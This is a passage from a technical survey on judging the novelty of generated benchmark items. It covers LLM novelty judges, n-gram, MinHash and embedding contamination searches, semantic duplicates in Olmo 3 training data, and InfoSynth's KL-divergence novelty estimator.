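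The verdicts feed into the reward for the model that writes the problems. For each new problem, R-Quest draws K = 8 others at random from a batch of about 2,000, and a frozen copy of the original small model compares the new problem with each of them. A single "same type" verdict cuts the reward to zero. Otherwise a valid problem earns min(s, 1 − s), where s is the share of the solver's attempts that reach its most common answer. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree, that is, when the problem is hard for the solver without being hopeless. If the judge would match a problem with a share p of the batch, the problem passes with probability of about

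(1 − p)^K

With K = 8, a problem passes 66% of the time if its type makes up 5% of the batch, but only 17% of the time if its type makes up 20%. By the same formula, even a problem unlike any other in the batch passes only 66% of the time if the judge wrongly matches 5% of unrelated pairs.

R-Quest greatly reduced repetition. By the fifth round, the five largest groups held 24% of its training problems, compared with 69% for R-Zero, which had started at 17% in the first round. The solver's ability improved much less. It averaged 51.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks with R-Quest, 51.0% when Li and colleagues left out the newness check, and 49.1% with R-Zero. Most of the gain over R-Zero therefore came from the other part of the method, which rejects faulty problems. Raising K to 16 reduced repetition further but made the solver worse, perhaps because it also suppressed harder versions of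 familiar exercises.

GPT-5.6-Sol did the grouping behind the 69% and the 24% without being told which method each problem came from. It used nearly the same definition of a repeated exercise as the small judge, so the drop shows that the small model applied the definition well enough to reduce the repetition a much larger model found. Li and colleagues report no check of either model's same-type judgments against human labels. The comparisons are also limited to one batch, but the question would work just as well with benchmark items in place of the other problems.

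### Generated programming problems and their graders

*AutoCode* allows a comparison between a model's ratings of newness and those of experts. It generates programming contest problems, each starting from a random problem on Codeforces, a contest site. A language model adds, removes or changes conditions, then writes two solutions to the new problem, a fast one and a slow one that tries every possibility. The system keeps the problem only if the two solutions give consistent answers on a large set of tests. This check raised the share of problems with a correct fast solution from 86% to 94%. All eight expert problem setters interviewed for the project said that they also often create problems by altering known ones.

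Elite competitive programmers then graded the problems. They rated novelty as yes, no or unknown, where yes meant that the problem had not appeared in earlier contests or archives as far as an experienced setter could tell. This standard is clearer than "out-of-distribution" because it specifies a reference set that the graders have spent years with.

Of the problems that passed the automatic check, 23% had novel or creative designs. Only 3.2% of problems were good enough for the ICPC or the IOI, the leading international contests for university and school students. This second figure is probably a share of all generated problems, which corresponds to about 4% of those that passed. *AutoCode* gives the share good enough for training models as 61.6% in one place and as over 80% in another. These agree if the 61.6%, like the 3.2%, is a share of all generated problems and the other figure counts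 only the 73% that apparently passed the check.

The models mostly put known algorithms or tricks into established kinds of problem. Their problems rarely needed an original idea and tended to test specialised knowledge or laborious coding. One example adapts a problem about two restaurant chains on a road network, where rivals may not occupy neighbouring junctions. The new version also forbids two restaurants of the same chain from being exactly two steps apart. According to the accompanying notes, the original approach no longer works, which puts the new version at step 3 of the five-step scale. Another example, presented as ICPC or IOI standard, asks for the fewest row and column flips that turn part of a grid into a "portal" with a solid border and an empty interior. It seems to combine an existing Codeforces problem about portals with the familiar operation of flipping whole rows and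 columns, so it is probably at step 4. If these examples are typical, experts can call a problem novel even when it isn't a new type of problem.

Problems that the experts judged novel were on average 498 points harder than their seeds on the Codeforces rating scale, while the others were about 108 points harder. Under the usual Elo formula, a competitor with an even chance of solving the seed has about a 5% chance of solving a problem 498 points harder and a 35% chance of solving one 108 points harder. The average increase for all problems was 334 points, which is consistent with the other two averages only if about 58% of the problems were judged novel, so these averages must cover a different selection from the one behind the 23%. Novelty and difficulty may be linked because a changed method makes a problem harder, or because a hard problem strikes a grader as new, as seems to have happened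 with the graduate-level questions in the AC/DC study.

The o3 model's novelty ratings barely correlated with those of the experts (0.11), and the correlation for quality was even lower (0.07). The experts agreed well with one another on quality (0.71), as did GPT-4o and o3 (0.72), but *AutoCode* gives no such figures for novelty. Disagreement among the experts could therefore explain part of the low novelty correlation, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Even if two experts' ratings correlated at only 0.3, a judge that perfectly tracked what they have in common would correlate at √0.3, or about 0.55, with either of them.

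### Research ideas and machine-learning solutions

Two other studies tested LLM judges of novelty more thoroughly, one on research ideas and the other on solutions to machine-learning competitions. Neither used benchmark items, so their results may not carry over in detail, but they show what can go wrong and what seems to help.

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) used reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, to select submissions whose originality the reviewers praised and others whose originality they disputed. They also had a model generate ideas in a single attempt and assumed these were less novel than the praised papers. An expert compared 30 pairs, each with one generated idea and one from a praised paper, without knowing the sources, and preferred the human idea every time. Six models then judged which of two ideas was more novel, or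 whether a single idea was novel enough for a leading conference.

Small changes in the prompt had large effects. One version stated that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. Another left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. On pairs that included a generated idea, this change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and altered its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Some of those verdicts may have changed from a clear choice to a tie, which counted as an error. On pairs of human ideas, the same change lowered accuracy by only about 7 points for GPT-5.4 but by 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. A test on human ideas alone would therefore have made GPT-5.4 look like the less prompt-sensitive of the two.

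When a model gives opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one is wrong, whether or not the labels are right. This instability also affects comparisons between generators. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing only the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. The stronger model's win rate moved by as much as 29 points.

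The largest reliable gain from showing a judge related papers was 16 points, and some judges gained nothing. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge at first agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After reading one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another, the judge had correctly called an idea a broad composition of known parts, but reversed its verdict when none of the retrieved papers contained the whole combination. Both cases fall under step 4, where a task joins known types, and more reading can't settle them unless the prompt specifies whether a combination counts as new.

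The other study had a much better result. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026), AI agents made repeated attempts at machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Three annotators scored 300 attempts on how far each departed from the agent's earlier ones, from 0 (routine) to 4 (a fundamental reframing of the problem). Their agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. Like kappa, this statistic corrects for chance agreement, and it can also take the order of the scores into account.

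Bhushan and colleagues compared three families of automatic measures with these scores. In the first, LLM judges read all the earlier attempts and use the annotators' scale. The second measures distances between embeddings. In the third, a model lists the main concepts in each attempt, such as "cross-validation", and the measure is either how many are new or how far they are from earlier ones.

| Measure | Correlation with human scores | 95% interval |
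|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 | 0.68 to 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, as judge | 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| Average distance to all earlier attempts | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.58 |
| Distance of concepts from earlier concepts | 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Share of concepts not seen before | 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.59 |

The best judge did better than any embedding measure, but the distance to the nearest attempt did nearly as well and takes much less compute. A weak judge was no better than several of the measures that need little compute. The prompt also mattered less here. When Bhushan and colleagues removed the examples from GPT-5's instructions, the correlation fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

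The gap between 0.73 here and 0.11 in *AutoCode* probably has a lot to do with the different questions the models were asked. The judge of competition attempts was given the whole reference set, which was at most nine earlier attempts, and a scale with an example for each level. To rate a contest problem's novelty, o3 would have needed information about what thousands of earlier problems require. The materials also differ, so this explanation is only plausible.

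Bhushan and colleagues also judged attempts against human work. Each competition had between 877 and 3,747 public solutions, so they used embeddings to retrieve the few nearest to an attempt and had GPT-5 compare the attempt with those. A model first summarised every solution in the same way, so that coding style would not affect the search. They also scored solutions written for a different competition, which should look about as unfamiliar as a competent solution can. These averaged 2.39 out of 4, compared with 1.42 for GPT-5's real attempts. The accuracy of the comparison with human work is unknown, because the human annotations cover only comparisons with an agent's own earlier attempts.

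### Building a usable judge

For test items, a good question to ask the model would be whether someone who knows how to solve one item could solve another without learning a new step. This question is about the solution method and leaves out difficulty, subject area and how interesting the items are. Spiesberger and colleagues asked a model a similar question when they searched for semantic duplicates. The prompt should also state whether an added condition or a combination of two known types counts as new. Because wording can affect the ratings so much, it is worth running two or three versions of the prompt and publishing the range of results.

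The comparison items have to come from the benchmarks that the claim is about, not from the generator's own archive. Converting all items to a common format before searching, as Bhushan and colleagues did with code, should make it easier to find matches that look different on the surface.

Researchers can then measure the judge's errors on pairs whose relation they already know. Suppose that a judge compares each generated item with its five nearest neighbours and that an item counts as new if all five verdicts are "different". If the judge wrongly matches 2% of unrelated pairs, a new item passes with probability 0.98⁵, or 90%. If it misses 20% of real matches, an old item with one real match among the five passes with probability 0.2 × 0.98⁴, or 18%. When 60% of the generated items pass, the correction for reviewer error from the previous section gives a true share of (60 − 18) / (90 − 18),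 or 58%. The answer changes a good deal if the judge or the search is worse:

| Real matches the judge misses | How often the search finds the real match | Old items that pass | Generated items that are really new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 18% | 58% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% | 46% | 31% |

About 60 known matches are enough to measure a miss rate of 20% to within 10 percentage points, and about 190 unrelated pairs are enough to measure a false-match rate of 2% to within 2 points. The unrelated pairs should be close neighbours, because random pairs are easy to tell apart and would make the judge look more accurate than it is. People have to label the neighbours, but a researcher can create the known matches by rewording benchmark items or changing their numbers.

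It is also safer if the judge and the generator are different models. A model that writes an old problem without recognising it may also fail to recognise it when judging. Bhushan and colleagues found no sign that GPT-5 favoured its own work, so favouritism may be less of a worry than shared gaps in knowledge. A judge that has already filtered the items is also a poor choice for measuring them, because it has passed every item that remains. Even a different model may share the generator's gaps. In *AutoCode*, GPT-4o's and o3's ratings of quality agreed closely, but o3's were almost unrelated to the experts', so a second model's agreement can't replace the labelled pairs.

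## Comparing items one by one

A reviewer or an LLM judge can recognise an old task only if someone first finds the item it repeats. Researchers usually search with a program that scores how similar two texts are and returns the closest matches from the reference set. Model developers use several of these scores to look for copies of benchmark items in training data. Finding no copy of a task is fairly weak evidence that the task is of a new type.

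### Shared word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The baker item ("A baker sells 12 loaves at $3 each. How much money does she take in?") has 15 words and therefore 13 runs of three, beginning with "A baker sells" and "baker sells 12". The florist item at step 2 has 12 such runs. The two items share three: "each how much", "how much money" and "much money does". Jaccard similarity turns this count into a score by dividing the number of shared sequences by the number of different sequences in the two texts together:

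J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the baker and the florist this is 3 / (13 + 12 − 3), or 0.14. The other examples from the five-step scale compare with the baker item as follows:

| Step | Three-word sequences | Shared | Jaccard similarity | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reworded | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 words |
| 2. Names and numbers changed | 12 | 3 | 0.14 | 5 words |
| 3. Condition added | 21 | 9 | 0.36 | 7 words |
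| 4. Joined to another type | 25 | 4 | 0.12 | 5 words |
| 5. Weighing puzzle | 26 | 0 | 0 | 2 words |

These scores are almost unrelated to newness. The reworded item is the same problem as the original, yet it scores 0, just like the weighing puzzle. The item with the added condition looks the least new, although it is the first on the scale that needs a different solution. The exact numbers depend on the examples, but the cause is general. Rewording breaks up runs of words, while adding a condition leaves most of the original sentence in place.

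*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two rules OpenAI used to detect contamination. OpenAI looked for 13 shared words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 shared characters for GPT-4. Neither rule would match any of the five examples to the baker item, because the longest shared run is seven words, or about 35 characters.

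Looking for shorter runs of matching words catches more copies but also produces false matches. Yang and colleagues give the example of two MMLU questions on group theory that each ask which of two statements are true. The statements are different, but the questions have the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). The options and their letters form a run of 12 words, so a ten-word rule treats the questions as copies.

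### MinHash

Comparing complete lists of word sequences takes too long when the reference set has millions of texts. MinHash avoids this by estimating Jaccard similarity from a short fingerprint of each text. A hash function gives every word sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The program hashes every sequence in a text and keeps only the smallest number.

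Suppose we pool the sequences of two texts. Each sequence in the pool is equally likely to have the smallest number, and both texts keep that number only if the sequence occurs in both. The probability that their smallest numbers match is therefore the number of shared sequences divided by the size of the pool, which is the Jaccard similarity. The baker item and its step 3 variant share 9 of 25 sequences, so their smallest numbers match with a probability of 36%. With k different hash functions, the share of matches estimates J with a standard error of

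√(J(1 − J) / k)

or about 0.04 for this pair when k is 128.

Programs also avoid comparing every pair of fingerprints. They divide the numbers in each fingerprint into b bands of r numbers and compare two texts only if at least one whole band agrees, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

With 16 bands of 8 numbers, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 95% chance of being compared. The baker item and its step 3 variant have a chance of less than 0.5%. MinHash finds nearly identical texts quickly, but it only estimates the overlap in word sequences, so it misses reworded items just as easily as calculating the overlap directly would.

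### The highest cosine similarity

Embeddings are meant to capture meaning, so they cope better with rewording. The usual measure of an item's newness is its distance from the nearest item in the reference set R:

newness(x) = 1 − max cos(x, r), over all r in R

In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) tested a measure of this kind on research papers. For each paper, they collected a pool of earlier papers on the same task, then changed the pool and checked whether the paper's novelty score moved in the right direction. Adding an exact copy of the paper to the pool lowered its score every time, and adding a paraphrase lowered it for 99% of papers. Embeddings therefore largely solve step 1, at least within one language.

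The measure also tends to detect step 2 if the generator keeps the setting. If the setting changes too, the item can end up far from its seed, as with the train question and the baker item. Step 3 causes the opposite error. An added condition changes few words and may hardly move the embedding, so an item that needs a different solution can look like a copy.

At step 4 the item has two sources and may not closely resemble either. Liu and Zhai tested something similar by rewording a quarter of a paper's claims and planting each one in a different earlier paper. The novelty score fell for only 66% of papers. Checking each part separately can help. OpenNovelty, a system in which a language model compares a paper's contributions with earlier work, recognised the planted material in 76–78% of papers whose claims had been spread across earlier papers, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases.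 For a test item, the parts would be the steps of its solution.

Choosing a similarity threshold for a match is also hard. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited all MMLU subjects. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 produced many false matches in algebra. They also translated test questions into Chinese. An embedding model that had worked well on most reworded English questions then found almost none of the originals, but a multilingual model found nearly all of them.

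### Reworded questions and matching code

Researchers began to take these gaps seriously when they saw how much training on reworded test questions could raise a model's score. Yang and colleagues used a language model such as GPT-4 to reword benchmark items without changing their meaning. After a model trained on the reworded GSM8K test questions, its score on the originals rose from 28.7% to 95.3%.

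In one comparison, a search for shared runs of ten words found none of the reworded MMLU questions. This was partly by design, because the rewording procedure replaced any version that such a search would catch. The result shows that rewordings this search misses are easy to make, but not how common they are.

"Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples" proposed a two-stage search. Embeddings retrieve the closest texts, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them is the same problem. In CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming tasks written by an OpenAI model, this search found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems (12.8%), even though it checked only the closest task for each problem. One of these tasks is to sum the numbers from 1 to n. The model could easily have written such a basic problem without copying it, but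 the problem would still not be new relative to HumanEval.

Yang and colleagues also found a step 2 pair within GSM8K. In the test problem, Emil will be half his father's age and twice his brother's when he turns 24, and the solver must find the sum of his father's and brother's current ages. A training problem about Diane, Alex and Allison has the same structure but different numbers. They left open whether this counts as contamination. But GSM8K items do sometimes repeat one another, so a few close matches among generated items don't make them worse than the benchmark.

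Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, compared solutions instead of questions. They took the reference solution to each MBPP and HumanEval problem and searched two collections of training data, the Pile and StarCoderData, for similar code. They first used edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They then used Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses that compares code structure and ignores variable names, to compare the 500 closest programs with the reference solution. Each program's final score was the higher of its edit-distance and Dolos scores, with 100 for a perfect match.

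Researchers found perfect matches in StarCoderData for 20.8% of the MBPP solutions and 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions, even though the dataset's makers had already removed text that matched these benchmarks. In the Pile, they found perfect matches for 3.6% and 12.2%, respectively.

The two measures are wrong in different cases. One program in StarCoderData repeats an MBPP solution almost exactly, but most of the code is commented out, so it would not run. It scored 91 on edit distance and 0 on structure. Another MBPP solution, which checks whether all the numbers in a list are different, has the same structure as a function that tests a property of a graph. That pair scored 93 on structure and 79 on edit distance.

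Comparing solutions comes closer to comparing methods, but very short solutions match many different programs. One MBPP problem asks for the closest smaller number than n, and its solution returns n − 1. Riddell and colleagues had only one reference solution for each problem, so their search can also miss an old problem that someone solved differently.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

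Spiesberger and colleagues applied the two-stage search to a much larger body of text to look for semantic duplicates. These are training items that share the logical core of a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if the wording is completely different. This can hold in only one direction. For example, someone who can list all the elements that two lists have in common can also say whether there are any, but someone who can say whether there are any can't necessarily list them.

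One study embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 GB of text in five datasets. It then searched each dataset for texts similar to the problems in MBPP and in CodeForces, a benchmark of 468 programming contest problems. For each problem, it took either the 100 closest texts or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair of problem and text, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs Flash flagged.

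They found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. Less than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8.

Standard methods for removing benchmark items from training data would have caught very few of the confirmed duplicates:

| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
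|---|---|---|
| 13 shared words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50 shared characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with a 13-word check | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures may understate how well the methods work on unfiltered data, because the Olmo team had already removed some benchmark material before the search. Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in one of the post-training datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

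A language model sorted the confirmed pairs by type of duplication. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. Paraphrases in the same language made up only 10% and 19%, respectively. Any method that looks for similar wording would therefore miss most of these duplicates.

Some of the pairs are debatable. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If we count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second. But a solver who knows only the second problem still has to think of this conversion, so the first problem requires something new under a strict definition of "method".

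To measure the judge's errors, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The first judge identified at least 96% of the pairs in which both problems were the same task. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates.

Because the judge misses some duplicates, and because the search covers only the closest texts, Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds. This is less certain for the 76% than it seems. A problem counts as duplicated if even one of its matches passes, and with 100 matches from each of five datasets there are up to 500 chances for an error. If just 0.3% of non-duplicates passed both checks, and the errors fell at random, the share of problems with at least one false match would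 be

1 − 0.997^500 = 78%

The second check was meant to prevent such errors, but ruling out an error rate of 0.3% would take about 1,000 labelled non-duplicates with no mistakes. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 90% of those problems had a duplicate as their closest match.

### How many neighbours to check

Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their single closest match, but 76% had one among the top 100 matches in each dataset. False matches may explain part of the increase, but a search that stops after one or a few neighbours can miss an old problem. The human reviewers of AC/DC's tasks saw three neighbours each, and ACD's filter uses five.

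A search of public benchmarks may not need to go as deep as the top 100 results. The Olmo 3 search covered about 350 million texts, so far more texts could outrank a real match than in a search of eight benchmarks' items. Still, Liu and Zhai found a similar problem in pools of only one or two thousand papers. They collected 197 cases in which a reviewer for the ICLR conference had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the paper's nearest-neighbour novelty score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, another paper was already closer, so the score did not change. The named work was typically around the eighth-closest paper, and someone who saw only the top three would have missed it more than half the time.

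Researchers can estimate how many neighbours the judge needs to read by making their own duplicates. They could take 100 benchmark items, change the setting and wording of each but keep the method, and use the altered versions to search for the originals. If 95 of the originals appear among the 20 nearest neighbours of their altered versions, 20 is a reasonable number. Testing with paraphrases alone would make the search look too good, because the original of a paraphrase nearly always ranks first.

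### Calibrating the scores

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, found that similarity scores followed systematic patterns even for human-written text that was not in the training data. The scores depended on the length of the text and on its subject. To correct for this, they divide each score by the median for comparable human text:

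calibrated similarity = raw similarity / median similarity of human text

A result of 1 means a text is as close to the training data as human writing on similar material, and a lower result means it is more novel. This measure was used to study what language models write, but the same correction would also work for benchmark items.

The result depends on which human text is used as the baseline. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the main patterns held when one set of approved answers replaced another as the baseline, but two of the models changed places in the novelty ranking.

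Scores for individual items should also be read with caution. In one GSM8K example, two models worked out the same travel time with the same two divisions and almost the same wording, but one answer scored 1.31 and the other 0.73. Averages over many items are more trustworthy. Davydov and colleagues also point out that nonsense looks novel because it resembles nothing in the training data. Generated items should therefore pass a correctness check before anyone measures their novelty.

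For generated test items, the most useful comparison figures come from known paraphrases and from ordinary items of the benchmark. Suppose that a researcher compares a generated set with GSM8K and gets these invented results:

| Items | Median highest similarity | Middle 90% of items |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K items, reworded | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| GSM8K items with new names and numbers | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.93 |
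| Ordinary GSM8K items, each compared with the others | 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.86 |
| Generated items | 0.72 | 0.58 to 0.85 |

Most of the generated items are clearly not paraphrases. But their calibrated similarity is 0.97 (0.72 / 0.74), so they are about as far from GSM8K as its own items are from one another. This would support a claim to have written more problems like GSM8K's, but not to have gone beyond them. The similarity ranges for reworded and ordinary problems also overlap, so a generated item at 0.84 could be a reworded problem or an ordinary one with a close neighbour.

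The comparison is fair only if every row uses a reference set of the same size, apart from the item left out. Adding items to a reference set can raise the highest similarity but never lower it, so the same generated items will look newer against a small set than a large one. A mixed benchmark such as MMLU needs a separate baseline for each subject, given how much Yang and colleagues' thresholds varied.

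Liu and Zhai's method is another way to test a newness score without human labels. A researcher can add a reworded copy of each generated item to the reference set and check that the original item's score falls. Adding an unrelated item should leave the score about the same. In their experiment, planting claims from a different paper had no effect on the nearest-neighbour measure, so the measure responded to a paper's own claims and not simply to any change in the reference set.

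Calibration can't make text similarity a reliable measure of whether two items use a similar method. An item that moves a familiar calculation to an unfamiliar setting will score low against any sensible baseline. A researcher who sends only the high-scoring items to a judge won't find out how often this happens. It is better to have the judge also read a random sample of the low-scoring items, each with enough neighbours to give an existing version of the problem a fair chance of being among them.

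## Comparing whole sets of items

Two sets of items can differ even if every item in one has a close match in the other. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's problems are about shopping and 10% are about travel, and a generator writes equal numbers of each. Each generated problem resembles problems in the benchmark, but the mix is quite different. Conversely, a generated set of 990 ordinary school word problems and ten weighing puzzles looks much like GSM8K on average, even though the puzzles are a new type relative to GSM8K. Measures that compare whole sets detect changes in the mix but can easily miss a few unusual items.

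### How InfoSynth measures novelty

Garg and colleagues built InfoSynth, which generates Python problems and also scores how novel a set of problems is. They treat the embeddings of the reference items as a sample from a distribution p and those of the new items as a sample from a distribution q. The novelty of the new set is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p:

D(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(x) log(q(x) / p(x)) dx

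If we use a few categories instead of embeddings, the integral becomes a sum. For the shopping and travel problems, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1), or 0.51. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and large when many new items lie where reference items are rare. Swapping the benchmark and the generated set changes the result to 0.37. A topic that only the reference set covers adds nothing to the sum, which is appropriate for a measure of novelty.

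Nobody knows p and q, so InfoSynth estimates the divergence from distances between items:

D ≈ (d / m) × Σ log(ν_k(i) / ρ_k(i)) + log(n / (m − 1))

Here m is the number of new items, n the number of reference items and d the number of dimensions. For each new item i, ν_k(i) is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, and ρ_k(i) is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new items. The sum is over all new items.

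The formula comes from estimating density. If a ball around item i needs radius ν to reach k reference items, the density of reference items there is about k / (n V ν^d), where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The density of new items is about k / ((m − 1) V ρ^d), with m − 1 because an item isn't its own neighbour. Dividing the second density by the first cancels k and V. The estimate is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the new items.

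The embeddings have 768 dimensions, far too many for reliable estimates from a few hundred items. Garg and colleagues therefore first apply UMAP, a method that reduces the number of dimensions while largely preserving which items are near each other. They recommend 8 to 12 dimensions. They run UMAP on all the sets together, because separate runs would produce coordinates that aren't comparable. In their tests, they averaged the score over ten runs with k = 4.

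UMAP doesn't fully preserve the distances between far-apart groups of items. Garg and colleagues argue that this matters little because the estimator relies mostly on close neighbours, and they use the scores only to rank sets. But if the generated items form a separate group, ν is itself one of these long distances, so the size of a high score is not very informative.

### The estimator on a number line

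The estimator is easier to understand in one dimension with k = 1. Take reference items at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and compare several sets of three new items with them:

| New items | What they could represent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1.1, 2.1 | Close paraphrases of old items | −1.61 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | Different items from the same range | 0 |
| 10, 11, 12 | Items in a distant region | 2.77 |
| 10, 20, 30 | Items even farther away and more varied | 1.08 |
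| 10, 10.1, 10.2 | Three versions of one distant item | 4.96 |

The items at 10, 11 and 12 are 7, 8 and 9 away from the nearest reference item, and each is 1 away from the nearest other new item. The average logarithm of ν/ρ is (ln 7 + ln 8 + ln 9) / 3, or 2.07, and adding ln(4 / 2) = 0.69 gives 2.77. For the items at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, every ν is 0.5 and every ρ is 1, so the average logarithm is −0.69 and adding 0.69 gives 0.

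Now suppose a model rewords the old items at 0, 1 and 2 in a uniform style that shifts every embedding by 10. The reworded items land on 10, 11 and 12 and also score 2.77, although the problems are the same. A shift this large is extreme, since embeddings usually keep a paraphrase close to its original, as Liu and Zhai found with research papers. But most generated items have no single original to stay close to, so a shift caused by style can add to the score without anyone noticing.

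The last two rows of the table show another weakness. Three versions of a single idea score far higher than three different ideas that are all at least as far from the reference set. This follows from the definition of KL divergence, which is high when the new items are concentrated where reference items are rare. Garg and colleagues report the same trade-off in their own sets, so they also measure diversity, using an entropy estimate that rises as a set's items spread out. A high novelty score with low diversity may mean that the generator keeps producing items on one unusual topic.

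### Tests on existing benchmarks

Garg and colleagues checked the measure on sets whose relation they thought they knew. Relative to 374 MBPP problems, HumanEval had low novelty, while 500 problems from APPS (a collection of mostly harder coding problems) and 3,511 from the coding site LeetCode had high novelty. HumanEval's low score fits training experiments that suggest it overlaps with MBPP.

When Garg and colleagues scored parts of LeetCode, such as its graph problems, against the whole collection, some estimates were negative, which a true KL divergence can never be. This can happen because each problem in a part has a match in the whole but may be far from the other problems in its own part, as in the first row of the table. They regard the negative estimates as harmless because nobody would need such a comparison in practice. However, a clearly negative score is a useful sign that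 a generated set consists of near copies.

The measure ranked these benchmarks sensibly, but the ranking doesn't show which differences between them affect the score. LeetCode and APPS problems require harder algorithms than MBPP, and they are also longer and usually include worked examples and limits on the input. Their high scores could come from either difference. HumanEval scored low even though its problems are function headers with descriptions and MBPP's are mostly single sentences, which is some evidence that format alone doesn't determine the score. All of these benchmarks are mainly human-written, so the comparison can't show how a language model's style affects the score.

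### The sets InfoSynth generated

InfoSynth generates problems in ten separate groups, each starting from a random sample of seeds (30 for most sets). At each step it chooses mutation or crossover with equal probability. In mutation, GPT-4o rewrites one problem into easier, equally difficult and harder versions. In crossover, it combines ideas from several problems into new ones. An optional selection step keeps only the two of three candidates with the lowest cosine similarity to the seeds and the problems generated so far. GPT-4o then writes a solution and tests for each problem, runs them and repairs them over several rounds. MinHash removes near copies, and a final step rewords each problem so that it covers unusual inputs, such as an empty list.

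Garg and colleagues made six sets of about 1,000 problems each from MBPP and LeetCode seeds, and dropped every problem whose solution failed its tests. They checked 100 problems from each set by hand and found 96% to 98% fully correct. The paper's table lists 539 of 1,002 problems as removed from one MBPP-based set and 163 of 997 from a LeetCode-based one, but the published model scores only fit if these are the numbers of problems that remained. If so, the LeetCode-based set lost about five in six of its problems.

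The generated sets were generally more novel and diverse than their seeds, but filtering and rewording lowered their novelty. Garg and colleagues think this happened because GPT-4o has memorised familiar kinds of problem and is worse at solving more novel ones. The problems that failed most often included repeated crossovers with several interacting conditions, which supports their explanation. But some of the rejected problems probably looked novel because they were confused or contradictory. The score can't distinguish these explanations, so someone would have to read a sample of the rejected problems.

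The selection step makes the novelty score weaker evidence, because InfoSynth first picks candidates for their distance in embedding space and then scores the set on a related distance. A candidate can pass because its topic or wording is unusual, even if it doesn't need a new method. It's also unclear whether selection raised the score. Garg and colleagues report in their text that it improved both novelty and diversity, but their captions describe higher diversity and lower novelty. The captions seem to fit the estimator better, since spreading the new items apart increases ρ, as with the items at 10, 20 and 30. The sets made without selection don't have this circularity, and they also scored as more novel than their seeds.

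The examples in the paper are fairly close to their seeds. One mutation changes the task of summing an array so that the array may contain lists nested to any depth. This is step 3 of the five-step scale, because a simple loop no longer works. Another series starts with filtering students by height and width and ends with filtering passwords by several rules. Garg and colleagues note that the versions need similar understanding and that the harder ones only take more code or bookkeeping. One crossover combines a sum of fourth powers with a sum over pairs of numbers, each adapted from one of the seeds, which is step 4. The prompts require easier and equally difficult versions to be conceptually similar to the seed, and crossovers to combine concepts from the problems supplied, so these results are consistent with the instructions.

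A separate check on topics has a similar limit. GPT-4o-mini labelled each problem with up to three topics from LeetCode's list, and the generated sets covered many of those topics more fully than MBPP did. This is good evidence of wider coverage than MBPP, but the check can't identify topics outside LeetCode's list.

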